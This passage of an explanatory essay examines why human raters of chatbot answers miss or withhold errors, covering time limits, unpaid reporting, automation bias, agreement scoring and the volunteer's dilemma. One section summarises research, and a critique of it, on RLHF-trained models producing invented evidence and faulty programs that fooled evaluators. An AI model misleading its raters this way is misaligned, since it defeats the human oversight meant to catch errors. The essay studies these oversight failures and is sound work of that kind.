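The bonus made no meaningful difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. A one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence, or less than a penny for each of the ten tables, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if vendors paid properly for correct flags. The result also fits the catch rates, because a bonus doesn't help people find errors if they don't know the rules.

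A better-supported idea is to make flagging easier. Beck and colleagues propose that one group judge whether the machine's suggestions are right and another group correct the ones flagged as wrong. The first group then has nothing to gain by calling a wrong answer correct.

This would probably produce more flags, including more mistaken ones, and someone has to pay the second group to sort them out. It could also waste knowledge, because Carla can say exactly why ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, while a colleague who receives only her flag would have to find out. She should be able to add an explanation, as long as the flag counts without one.

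Alternatively, the developer could require the same work for every answer. NVIDIA's raters had to justify whichever response they preferred, so calling the better-looking answer good didn't save them any writing. This removes the temptation to ignore an error to save effort, but it makes every rating slower and more expensive.

The experiment may understate how much effort discourages reporting in a real job. It had only ten tables, and Beck and colleagues note that the typing might feel more burdensome as a task goes on. Typing one number also takes far less effort than explaining what is wrong with a 500-word answer. In the 2011 survey experiment, more filters and harder follow-ups both increased the effect. On the other hand, a professional who rates medical answers may care more about errors than someone paid £1.95 to check emissions figures.

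### Timers

The participants could spend as long as they liked on each table, but many raters can't. Vendors often give each task an average estimated time (AET) and use it to judge raters or calculate their pay.

Much of the evidence about AETs comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, who surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. This evidence needs some caution, because the organisers, a union and an advocacy group, tested the questionnaire on union members and then recruited openly, so people with grievances had more reason to respond. They asked workers what they thought of their deadlines but didn't measure how many errors the workers missed. Some of the published percentages also don't add up. For example, 63% of workers often worried about money and 26% sometimes did, which makes 89%, but the stated total is 86%.

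The survey is good evidence that some raters have too little time to work accurately, but weaker evidence of how many do. Of the workers surveyed, 69% had to meet AETs, and more than half of those, at least a third of the whole sample, felt that the times were often too short to do the task accurately.

The interviews include examples of what "too short" means. A worker at the vendor Telus had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on essay-length texts. A fact-checker at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, also had five minutes per task and felt like "a factory worker for knowledge".

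One GlobalLogic rater had her time limit cut from 30 minutes per task to 15, according to Bansal's investigation in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Rachael Sawyer, another GlobalLogic rater, had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Rebecca Jackson-Artis was first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but within days her team leaders were asking why she was taking so long. Two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

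Contractors have complained about the pace of rating work since at least 2023. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg report on contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, at "breakneck speeds". In May 2023, a contract worker for the vendor Appen wrote to the US Congress that the pace would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

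Cutting a timer in half reduces the time for checking by more than half, because the reading takes just as long as before. Suppose a task contains two 500-word responses, the rater reads 250 words a minute, and it takes her two minutes to look up each factual claim:

| Timer | Time left after reading | Claims she can look up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 26 minutes | 13 |
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 5 |
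| 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 0 |

Even three lookups in ten minutes is a generous estimate, since it leaves the rater almost no time to choose a score. If she finds an error and spends three minutes explaining it, she can look up one claim instead of three, which makes a second error harder to find.

### What an unpaid report costs

Some raters also work for free when they exceed the time allotted for a task. The Telus worker with the three-hour video said that someone who spent ten minutes on a five-minute task would be paid for five.

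Another Telus worker earned $14 an hour. At that rate a five-minute task pays about $1.17, however long it really takes. Suppose that reading an answer and rating it takes exactly five minutes, and any report comes on top:

| What the rater does | Time | Pay | Real hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the answer without comment | 5 minutes | $1.17 | $14.00 |
| Flags it with a short note | 8 minutes | $1.17 | $8.75 |
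| Looks up the facts and explains the error | 10 minutes | $1.17 | $7.00 |

If one answer in four contains an error that takes five extra minutes to explain, a rater who reports every error needs 75 minutes for 12 tasks, and her real pay falls 20%, to $11.20 an hour. Over 29 hours, the median paid week in the survey, she would earn about $325. A colleague who noticed the same errors but didn't report them would earn $406.

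Each full explanation costs the rater as much as she would earn from another task. Her unpaid time is part of the effort *c* in the formula for the reporting threshold, and here it costs her far more than Beck and colleagues' bonus. A vendor could remove that cost by paying for the time she spends explaining, perhaps up to a limit to prevent overly long explanations.

The calculation assumes that another task is waiting, but often none is. Two thirds of the workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when none were available. A rater with an empty queue loses no money by writing a careful report, though she isn't paid for writing it. Raters who are paid for every minute lose no money directly either, but a record of slow work may still get them into trouble with a supervisor.

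Some projects have a harsher rule. The former Outlier worker described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing to anyone who hadn't finished. A rater who spots an error in the 57th minute and needs five minutes to explain it risks the whole hour's pay. The same worker faced this risk when trying to break a model. Under such a rule, the risk of losing pay by reporting an error is almost zero early in the task and high near the end, when a careful reader is most likely to have found it.

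### Haste can hide errors or silence reports

Much of the damage from haste probably happens before raters have an error to report. Someone who has five minutes for a three-hour video never sees most of it, so they can't notice the errors there. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic and a member of the union, said raters were instructed to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on their own research. That would also make errors harder to notice, because raters would be checking Google's AI with Google's AI, and may well get the same mistake back and take it as confirmation.

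Jackson-Artis's case is closer to a failure to report. She doubted her ability to get the facts right, and she worried about someone with bladder cancer reading the treatment details she was entering. But she didn't have time to resolve her doubts, or a manager who wanted to hear about them. A supervisor had told her not to worry about what she was "putting out there".

In the emissions experiment, participants who took longer over the task caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This is consistent with a lower threshold for flagging among slower workers, perhaps combined with better checking. But the experiment did not assign time at random, and slower people may just be more cautious. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero, and the link appeared only in the regression. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work by Rastogi and others, which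 found that people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide.

A vendor could test whether its raters are missing errors or noticing them without reporting them. It could pause the task timer for a random half of its raters whenever they open the comment box, and leave the time for reading and checking unchanged. If those raters report more of the errors the vendor has planted, the others were probably noticing errors and not reporting them. If extra time for comments makes no difference but extra time for checking does, the raters weren't finding the errors. Both problems could be present, and the remedies are cheap enough to try together.

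### Whether skipping a task is a report

Raters who run out of time sometimes escalate or skip the task instead of submitting a bad rating. More than 60% of workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said they do this at least occasionally because the AET is too short, and 33% said they do it frequently every week. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of everyone surveyed or only of the workers with AETs.

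The survey also combines two different responses. Escalating a task means passing it to someone else, usually a supervisor or a more specialised rater. This is a report if the rater adds that the answer looks dangerous, but if she says only that she needs more time, she is complaining about the deadline, although her complaint might lead someone to look at the answer.

A skip on its own isn't a report, because nobody can tell from it that the answer is wrong. The rater might have skipped a good answer because it was long, upsetting or about a difficult subject such as astrophysics. If she noticed an error before skipping, she withheld it, as Carla did.

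Skipping is still much better than marking a wrong answer correct. Carla's rating puts a false label in the data, while a skip leaves a gap that the next rater may fill properly. The risk is that raters will keep skipping a difficult answer until it reaches someone who never skips, who may be an expert or may just be less careful.

A developer could learn from skips by counting them for each answer. If four out of five raters skip the same answer, it probably deserves a closer look from someone who isn't being timed. A short menu of reasons for skipping would help more, provided that it includes "I think this is wrong but can't check it in time" and raters can choose that option with a single click. Ben could use it for the warfarin answer without writing anything or being sure he was right.

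## Trust in automation and in fluent answers

A rater who has plenty of time and is paid fairly for every error she flags can still approve a wrong answer because she trusts it. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The fluency effect is the tendency to judge a statement truer when it is easy to read. Both matter for chatbots because their answers come from a machine and usually read smoothly.

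Neither is the same as silence, because someone who believes a wrong answer, as Ana did with the warfarin answer, has nothing to report. But trust can also make a rater drop a doubt she already has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on AI risks, gives two reasons why people follow bad advice from automated systems: they overlook signs of an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. In the first case the error goes unnoticed, but a rater who sees a sign of an error and defers to the system anyway is in much the same position as Ben.

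Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes them as omission and commission errors. Suppose software highlights doubtful sentences for a rater to check. She makes an omission error if she skips a false sentence because the software didn't highlight it, and a commission error if she accepts a false sentence because the software marked it as verified. Omission errors are especially easy to make because a missing alert gives her no reason to look.

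### A doubt outside one's field

Suppose Elena, a translator, rates a confident answer about desalination that cites three journal articles. It says a litre of seawater contains about 350 grams of salt, when the true figure is about 35 grams. That strikes her as a lot, but she knows nothing about seawater, and the answer looks well researched. She decides she must be wrong and approves it.

This error counts as doubted, because Elena suspected it during the task, even if she no longer did when she submitted her rating.

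Trust makes a rater doubt an answer less, whereas effort and penalties raise the amount of doubt she needs before she reports it. An odd-looking figure is less likely to be an error when errors are rare, so if Elena believes that well-sourced answers are almost never wrong, she has little reason to flag this one.

If answers with citations really are highly reliable, a rater who defers to them is being sensible, and she is just unlucky when one is wrong. Her deference is automation bias if the model includes citations as often in wrong answers as in right ones and she still treats them as evidence of accuracy.

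Elena's situation is common. Only 13% of the workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed said they were never assigned tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge to someone who had it, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Elena can now rate the answer's clarity and tone instead of sending it to a chemist, so it's possible that nobody qualified will ever check the part about the salt.

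### Assertive answers

In an early test of how style affects raters, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then checked the answers for seven types of error, including factual ones, and could look facts up online. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, they found:

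| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the answers where the researchers found the most. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but about a tenth as many in assertive ones.

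The exact figures are uncertain. The researchers' sample covered five styles, so each percentage in the last column is based on at most 60 answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they admit that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between the two counts is four times as wide for assertive answers as for cautious ones, which is hard to attribute to careless counting.

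The crowdworkers may also have noticed more errors than the table shows. In the first of the paper's two experiments, four people judged each answer and the majority view counted, so an error that only one of them caught would not appear in the results. The experiment on tone used a similar set-up. Some of the missing errors may therefore have been noticed but outvoted, like the nurse's rating in the warfarin example.

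Haste probably contributed too. Workers earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Haste helps explain why workers missed errors in every style. It would explain the effect of tone only if people in a hurry rely on a confident tone instead of checking, which seems quite likely.

Ease of reading mattered less than confidence. When Hosking and colleagues had the models answer in simple or complex language, crowdworkers found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers found them in 25% and 18.6%. The crowdworkers missed most of the errors either way, so this is weak evidence that ease of reading itself makes raters miss errors.

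However, a good or bad overall impression can affect judgements about facts. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different question. The workers rated these as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of what the user had asked. Similarly, in three rounds of chatbot evaluations, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025, *Plausibility as Failure*) found that people often confused criteria such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well formed.

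### Models that became more persuasive

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human judgements makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward model that stands in for human raters. The researchers compared answers from the same models before and after this training.

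In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general preferences.

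Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved more of the output. They also accepted far more of the wrong answers:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Some of the trained programming model's faulty programs passed every test the students wrote and were harder to read. In one example, the student failed to notice that the trained model's program was wrong, although it passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program was recognized as wrong even though it passed 58%.

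In the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they didn't have to write corrections. They had no reason to keep quiet about errors, so most of the errors they passed were ones they hadn't noticed or weren't sure about.

Their confidence ratings help to separate the two. After training, readers more often accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence, which suggests that they had noticed nothing. The students mostly accepted faulty programs with 75% confidence, so they seem to have had some doubt. This is more telling because many admitted to doubt even though it cost them money. A student who saw a 60% chance that a program was correct could expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and only $3.20 for claiming 75%.

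Two problems limit what the study can show about training. First, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or several thousand words, which nobody can read in three minutes, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument. The second problem is worse. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

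They corrected this for the general reward model, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model's score no longer improved while its performance on the task got worse. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or fix the other two set-ups, though they found the programming data was also cut short.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about people much less. Whatever made the trained reading model persuasive, human evaluators who were paid for accuracy read its wrong answers and accepted most of them.

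### Reviewing a machine's suggestions

Many raters now see other machine output alongside the answer, such as a suggested label or fact-check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, while others saw a language model's suggested tags.

People who saw the model's suggestions weren't any faster, but they were generally more confident and often adopted the model's tags. They did no worse on basic comprehension questions, so inattention is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers used the resulting tags as the answer key for the same kind of model, its score went up. The task is subjective, so accepting a suggestion wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer who saw only the higher score and the confident reviewers would think the model had passed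 an independent check.

It is easier to tell whether assistance helps or harms raters when they are judging factual claims. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Later that year, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at the same company tested different kinds of assistance in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, while individual crowdworkers without help were right 75.1% of the time.

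The automated fact-checker's confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Having people check those sentences and the machine check the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the fact-checker could still help people with those difficult sentences. They gave separate groups of about 70 people different parts of its output, and compared them with a group that had no help:

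| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
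| Two opposing cases, as in a debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with quoted evidence clearly improved accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the machine was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and a verdict helped even more when the machine was right but misled people when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. People were still misled when warned that the verdict might be incorrect.

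Elena can compare a quotation with the sentence she is checking. A verdict supplies a conclusion, and an explanation gives her a reason to stop looking. This result is a useful warning for designers of rating software, because an explanation seems like the more generous help.

The benefit didn't last. In a later round, the same pool of raters, now with more practice, scored 82.7% on the full set without help. Seeing evidence no longer improved their judgement of the hard sentences, and seeing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than people working alone. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting the assistance as raters improve.

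Their task also discouraged raters from expressing doubt. They could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions asked them to avoid it, and the researchers scored it as incorrect. These rules make sense in a study of accuracy, but on a real project they would teach people like Ben to guess, and the guesses would hide uncertainty that a developer might want to know about. Model-written critiques, which OpenAI has tested with its raters, raise the same question of whether help improves people's judgement or replaces it.

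### Raters who use chatbots

Some raters consult AI even when their rating software doesn't offer a machine's opinion. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater who was instructed to ask Gemini when he didn't know something, told the media outlet More Perfect Union that managers wanted as many data points as possible, so raters should "just ask Gemini, be done in five minutes" and move on. This is one worker's account of the policy, but it suggests that raters can end up relying on AI without trusting it much, because a manager has ruled out the alternative.

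Contractors on OpenAI's projects, by contrast, are not allowed to use AI for their work. In September 2026, Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several of them for doing so. One contractor said people lost their jobs over it "all the time". Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

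Contractors who review other people's work check for AI use by looking for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which is unreliable according to their instructions, or to tell a worker what made them suspicious. They also can't use AI for their own reviews, including Grammarly and AI translation. This protects the human judgement that OpenAI is paying for, but it makes comments harder to write for reviewers whose English is weak.

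A dismissed contractor told Cox that they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work, which sounds more like fatigue than trust in AI. But the effect on reporting is similar, because a rater who pastes an answer into a chatbot and submits the result may never read it closely enough to doubt it.

### Why a similar model may repeat the error

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a source that makes different mistakes. Two versions of a model, or two models trained on much the same text, may make the same mistake, and their agreement will then make it look correct.

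Suppose Ben puts the chance of an error in the warfarin answer at 60% and asks a chatbot to check it. The chatbot approves 90% of correct answers. If its mistakes are very different from those of the model that wrote the answer, it might approve only 20% of that model's wrong answers. Its approval should then lower Ben's estimate to 25%. If it makes most of the same mistakes and approves 80% of the wrong answers, its approval should lower his estimate only to 57%.

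Ben may treat the similar model as an independent expert. If he does, his doubt falls to 25% when it should barely have moved, and he passes the answer. He feels that he has done his duty by checking, but he is less likely to report the error than if he had asked nobody.

Asking the same model again can help. Jain and colleagues measured their fact-checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it reached its most common verdict. Greater agreement went with greater accuracy, so a rater has good reason to doubt a model that keeps changing its answer. Consistent answers are less reassuring, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Lauzon would have learned more by asking Gemini for sources and reading them, since a genuine quotation comes from outside the model.

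Researchers can also miss errors that an AI system shares with their answer key. In the experiment by Baltay and colleagues, 51 Hungarian high-school students examined 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI system. The system had learned from labels in the same public collection that supplied the answer key. Its help raised the students' accuracy, as measured by that key, from 60.4% to 65.3%.

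A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the X-rays and considered 23 of them too ambiguous to judge. On the other 27, the gain was small, from 78.4% to 80.8%, and could be chance. The three graders also found signs of arthritis in five knees that the collection labelled healthy, but did not consider any knee healthy that it labelled arthritic. When the AI repeated one of those five healthy labels, students gained a point for agreeing with it and lost one for spotting the arthritis.

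The new grades may be wrong. The three doctors often disagreed before they discussed the cases, and they may have been stricter than the people who made the original labels. But the problem applies directly to gold tasks, the test items vendors use to check raters. If a vendor drafts the answer key with a model similar to the one under review, a rater who flags an error both models make will lose accuracy points. After that happens a few times, she may notice the next such error and not report it.

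### When people distrust the machine

People also reject machine output that is correct. In the DeepMind experiments, raters who saw a correct verdict with the reasoning behind it still gave the wrong answer about 15% of the time, compared with 21% for raters who saw evidence alone. Some of these errors were probably ordinary mistakes rather than signs of distrust. Raters who saw search results alone or two opposing cases did about as well as people without help, and may have ignored the material.

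A cautious tone can also make raters suspicious. The crowdworkers in the 2023 study reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Raters may therefore flag a model that admits uncertainty more often than one that is confidently wrong.

Raters seem more likely to trust a machine's verdict when it comes with a reason or a confidence score and they can't easily check it. They are more likely to distrust it when the answer is hedged or when they are already sceptical of AI, as in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

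Raters who distrust a model flag more of its answers than raters who trust it, including more answers that are correct. This may be worthwhile when the model is often wrong. But when it is nearly always right, sceptical raters will mostly flag correct answers, and people who read the flags may stop taking them seriously.

### Recording a judgement before the machine's

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. In the X-ray experiment, students also chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's verdict, then submitted a final diagnosis.

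This order also leaves a record of doubts that people later discard. If Ben first says that the warfarin answer is probably wrong, then sees an automated fact-check and changes his mind, the developer can see both judgements and could send every such reversal to a pharmacist. Without the first judgement, Ben's rating would look the same as Ana's.

The method works less well when the answer itself is what persuades the rater, because she has to read it before judging it. A developer could ask Elena to guess how much salt a litre of seawater contains before showing her the response, but doing this for every claim would be impractical for most projects. The developer could instead use software to choose a few figures from each answer, ask Elena to guess those, and have her explain any large gap between her guess and the model's figure.

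## Agreement checks and shared responsibility

Vendors often give the same answer to several raters, so that one can catch what another misses. But having colleagues on the same task can also stop raters from reporting errors. One reason is conformity, which means changing a judgement to match other people's. Carla conforms if she flags the warfarin answer and then withdraws the flag because two colleagues passed it. Another is diffusion of responsibility, which means leaving a report to somebody else, as Carla does if she never flags the answer because she assumes one of her colleagues will.

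Hiding her colleagues' ratings would make it harder for Carla to conform, but it wouldn't reduce diffusion of responsibility, because knowing that she has colleagues is enough to cause it.

### Consensus meetings

At GlobalLogic's consensus meetings, raters who disagreed could face pressure to conform. In the investigation reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, one rater told Bansal that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers".

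Casilli, the sociologist, told Bansal that the most motivated people typically sway such a group, or those with "stronger cultural capital", roughly the education and manner that others associate with authority. A nurse who knows about warfarin could therefore lose the argument to a more eloquent colleague without that knowledge.

This is one worker's account, and it doesn't show how often raters gave in or how often they had been right. Bansal also reports researchers' view that working together can improve accuracy. For example, Carla can explain the bleeding risk to Ana, who then has a good reason to change her rating. In a vote without discussion, Ana and another rater who knows nothing about warfarin would outvote Carla.

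A poor argument can mislead raters by sounding authoritative. In *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014), crowdworkers suggested descriptions of a picture and voted for the best one. One winning description mentioned a metal gate blocking a stone staircase up to an ancient aqueduct. The researchers suspected that it won votes because this detail sounded authoritative, even if it was false. That is a guess about a single picture, but it fits the evidence that raters miss more errors in assertive answers.

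When a rater changes a rating in a meeting, the final record shows the same agreement whether the rater was persuaded or just gave in. If Ana convinces Ben that he misremembered a warning about painkillers, he no longer has an error to report. But Carla is withholding an error if she gives in while still certain that the answer is dangerous.

### How agreement scores can reward silence

Raters can feel pressure to conform without ever meeting. Some projects score them on how often they match their colleagues. Economists call a scheme that pays for matches "output agreement", and *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) explains that a rater's expected pay under such a scheme depends on the chance that a colleague gives the same report.

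Suppose a fraction q of raters would flag the warfarin answer. Carla's flag matches a randomly chosen colleague with probability q, and her silence matches with probability 1 − q, so silence is more likely to match whenever q is below one half. If q is 0.3, she matches 30% of the time by flagging and 70% by staying silent. If the vendor instead compares her with the majority of seven colleagues, her flag matches only 13% of the time.

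Being certain doesn't help a rater when her score depends on what her colleagues answer and not on whether she is right. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls such scoring schemes "disguised guessing games". A player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write "lynx", since few others will know the species.

Agreement scores also reward raters for reporting errors that others would have reported anyway. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, participants caught most of the errors that looked like slips but missed most of those they could spot only by knowing the rules. If their pay had depended on matching each other, they would have earned more by flagging the slips and leaving the harder errors unreported.

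According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025), the problem can get worse over time. In the paper's model, part of a rater's impression of an answer is common to all raters, and the rest is personal. Suppose the two parts vary equally, and everyone starts by flagging the most suspicious 10% of answers. A rater who finds an answer just suspicious enough to flag can expect a colleague to flag it only 23% of the time, so she does better by passing it. She would match most often by flagging only about one answer in 200. As more raters do this, flags become even less likely to match, until nobody flags anything.

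Real raters have other motives, and agreement is often a good guide to the truth. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), researchers' judgements matched the crowd's majority vote on 98.2% of 1,000 descriptions of pictures and answers to questions about them. But few people can check a claim about a drug interaction as easily as a simple statement about a picture, which anyone can check by looking.

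The cut-offs for removing careless workers can be lenient. *DynaSent* (2020) dropped people who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, while acknowledging that some may have had "a genuinely different perspective". *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) discarded the work of people who agreed with the majority less than 25% of the time, and later accepted only those who had agreed at least half the time. Carla would easily pass these tests if she disagreed only about an occasional medical answer. She has more to lose when a bonus or ranking counts every match.

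The same tests can also let careless people through. Most of the Reddit posts in *Brexit Means Brexit* were neither for nor against Brexit, so someone who clicked "neither" every time without reading would have scored well.

Nobody seems to know how many chatbot raters' pay depends on agreeing with each other. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), the industry usually monitors people who rate pairs of answers by comparing their ratings with those of experts. That method suits Carla, as long as the expert knows about warfarin.

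### When the gold answer is wrong

Gold tasks are scored against a fixed answer, not colleagues' opinions, so they protect a lone expert if that answer is right. If it is wrong, she loses points for being correct, as in the X-ray experiment.

*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) examines instructions given to data workers and finds that "accurate" meant whatever the client believed to be true. Workers also tend to assume the client knows best. Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), in *Whose Ground Truth?*, cite earlier research in which workers tried to judge ambiguous cases as the client would.

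A wrong gold answer can teach raters to keep quiet and also make them doubt themselves. If the answer key lists ibuprofen as safe to take with warfarin, a rater who correctly thought the combination was dangerous may conclude that he was mistaken and stop suspecting similar answers.

A vendor may never find out that a gold task's answer is wrong, because the mistake looks like the rater's. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, argue that annotators easily get the blame for flaws in a task's design because they do the work. A vendor could look for gold tasks that several otherwise accurate raters fail, and check those tasks' answers before lowering anyone's score. It should do this early, because raters may soon learn to give the expected answer, which would hide the error.

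### The volunteer's dilemma

Diffusion of responsibility can occur even if nobody scores raters on agreement. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person's action is enough to benefit everyone, but anyone who acts must give something up. Each player would therefore rather someone else acted, and if nobody does, they all lose.

Suppose n raters know that the warfarin answer is wrong, and one report is enough to get it fixed. Everyone gains b if it is fixed, no matter who reports it. (In the earlier formula, b was the reward a rater got for their own correct flag.) A rater who reports loses c, which is less than b, and the raters can't consult each other.

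If everybody else were sure to report, Carla would stay silent, and if nobody else would, she would report. Between these extremes is an equilibrium in which every rater stays silent with the same probability, x, and nobody can do better by changing. Carla gets b − c if she reports. If she stays silent, she gets b unless the other n − 1 raters are all silent too, so her expected gain is b × (1 − x^(n−1)). In equilibrium the two must be equal, which gives

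x^(n−1) = c/b

The chance that all n raters stay silent is x^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If reporting costs a fifth of what a fix is worth to each rater, the results are:

| Raters who know of the error | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

Adding witnesses makes a report less likely. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, shows that when several people can volunteer but only one has to do the work, the chance that nobody acts still rises with group size.

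Using more than one rater can still help, because in practice not everyone notices the error. Suppose each rater has an independent 30% chance of noticing it and doesn't know who else has. With two raters, nobody notices 49% of the time, and anyone who does notice gains by reporting. With five, the error goes unreported only 17% of the time. With ten, it would go unreported 3% of the time if everyone who noticed it reported it, but the figure stays at 17% because they sometimes leave the reporting to others. Extra raters are therefore most useful for errors that few people can spot.

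The game also assumes that one report is enough. A filter like the one NVIDIA used may discard a lone dissenting rating, so Carla would need another rater to agree with her. With such a filter, she can't safely leave the error to one colleague, but she also has less reason to report it herself.

How far the game applies depends on the kind of report. Every rater has to submit a rating, and a flag may be part of that job. A message to a supervisor about a recurring error fits the game better because it is extra work that any one rater could do. The game also assumes that raters care whether the answer gets fixed. If they don't, b is close to zero and even a sole witness may stay silent.

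### Open secrets at work

Research on employees supports the idea that people become less willing to raise a problem with management when their colleagues know about it too. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) examined this in three studies. The university where some of the researchers worked summarises them in Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019).

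Three studies found that people were less willing to speak up about problems they thought were common knowledge. The first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company. The second was a laboratory experiment in which 163 undergraduates worked in a hierarchy, and the third gave 440 working adults in the US a scenario to respond to. The effect held in all three after the researchers adjusted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they expected it to make a difference. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to discourage people from speaking up, separately from fear and futility.

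The company survey alone couldn't show that shared knowledge causes silence. For example, a problem might become common knowledge because it is hard to fix. The experiments help with this, but students and people imagining a workplace have less at stake than someone whose job depends on a manager.

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be especially likely when employees' coworkers have good relationships with managers, because it's then easy to believe that a coworker will speak up. Many contract raters barely know their coworkers, let alone anyone at the AI company. They may have less reason to rely on each other to report an error, although they could still assume that the company already knows about it.

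Raters can share knowledge of a model's weaknesses before the public finds out. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews told a user to put glue on pizza. A GlobalLogic super rater told Bansal that people who had worked on the model "weren't really that surprised", because they had seen plenty of strange output. The rater didn't say whether they had reported it, so this isn't evidence that they stayed silent.

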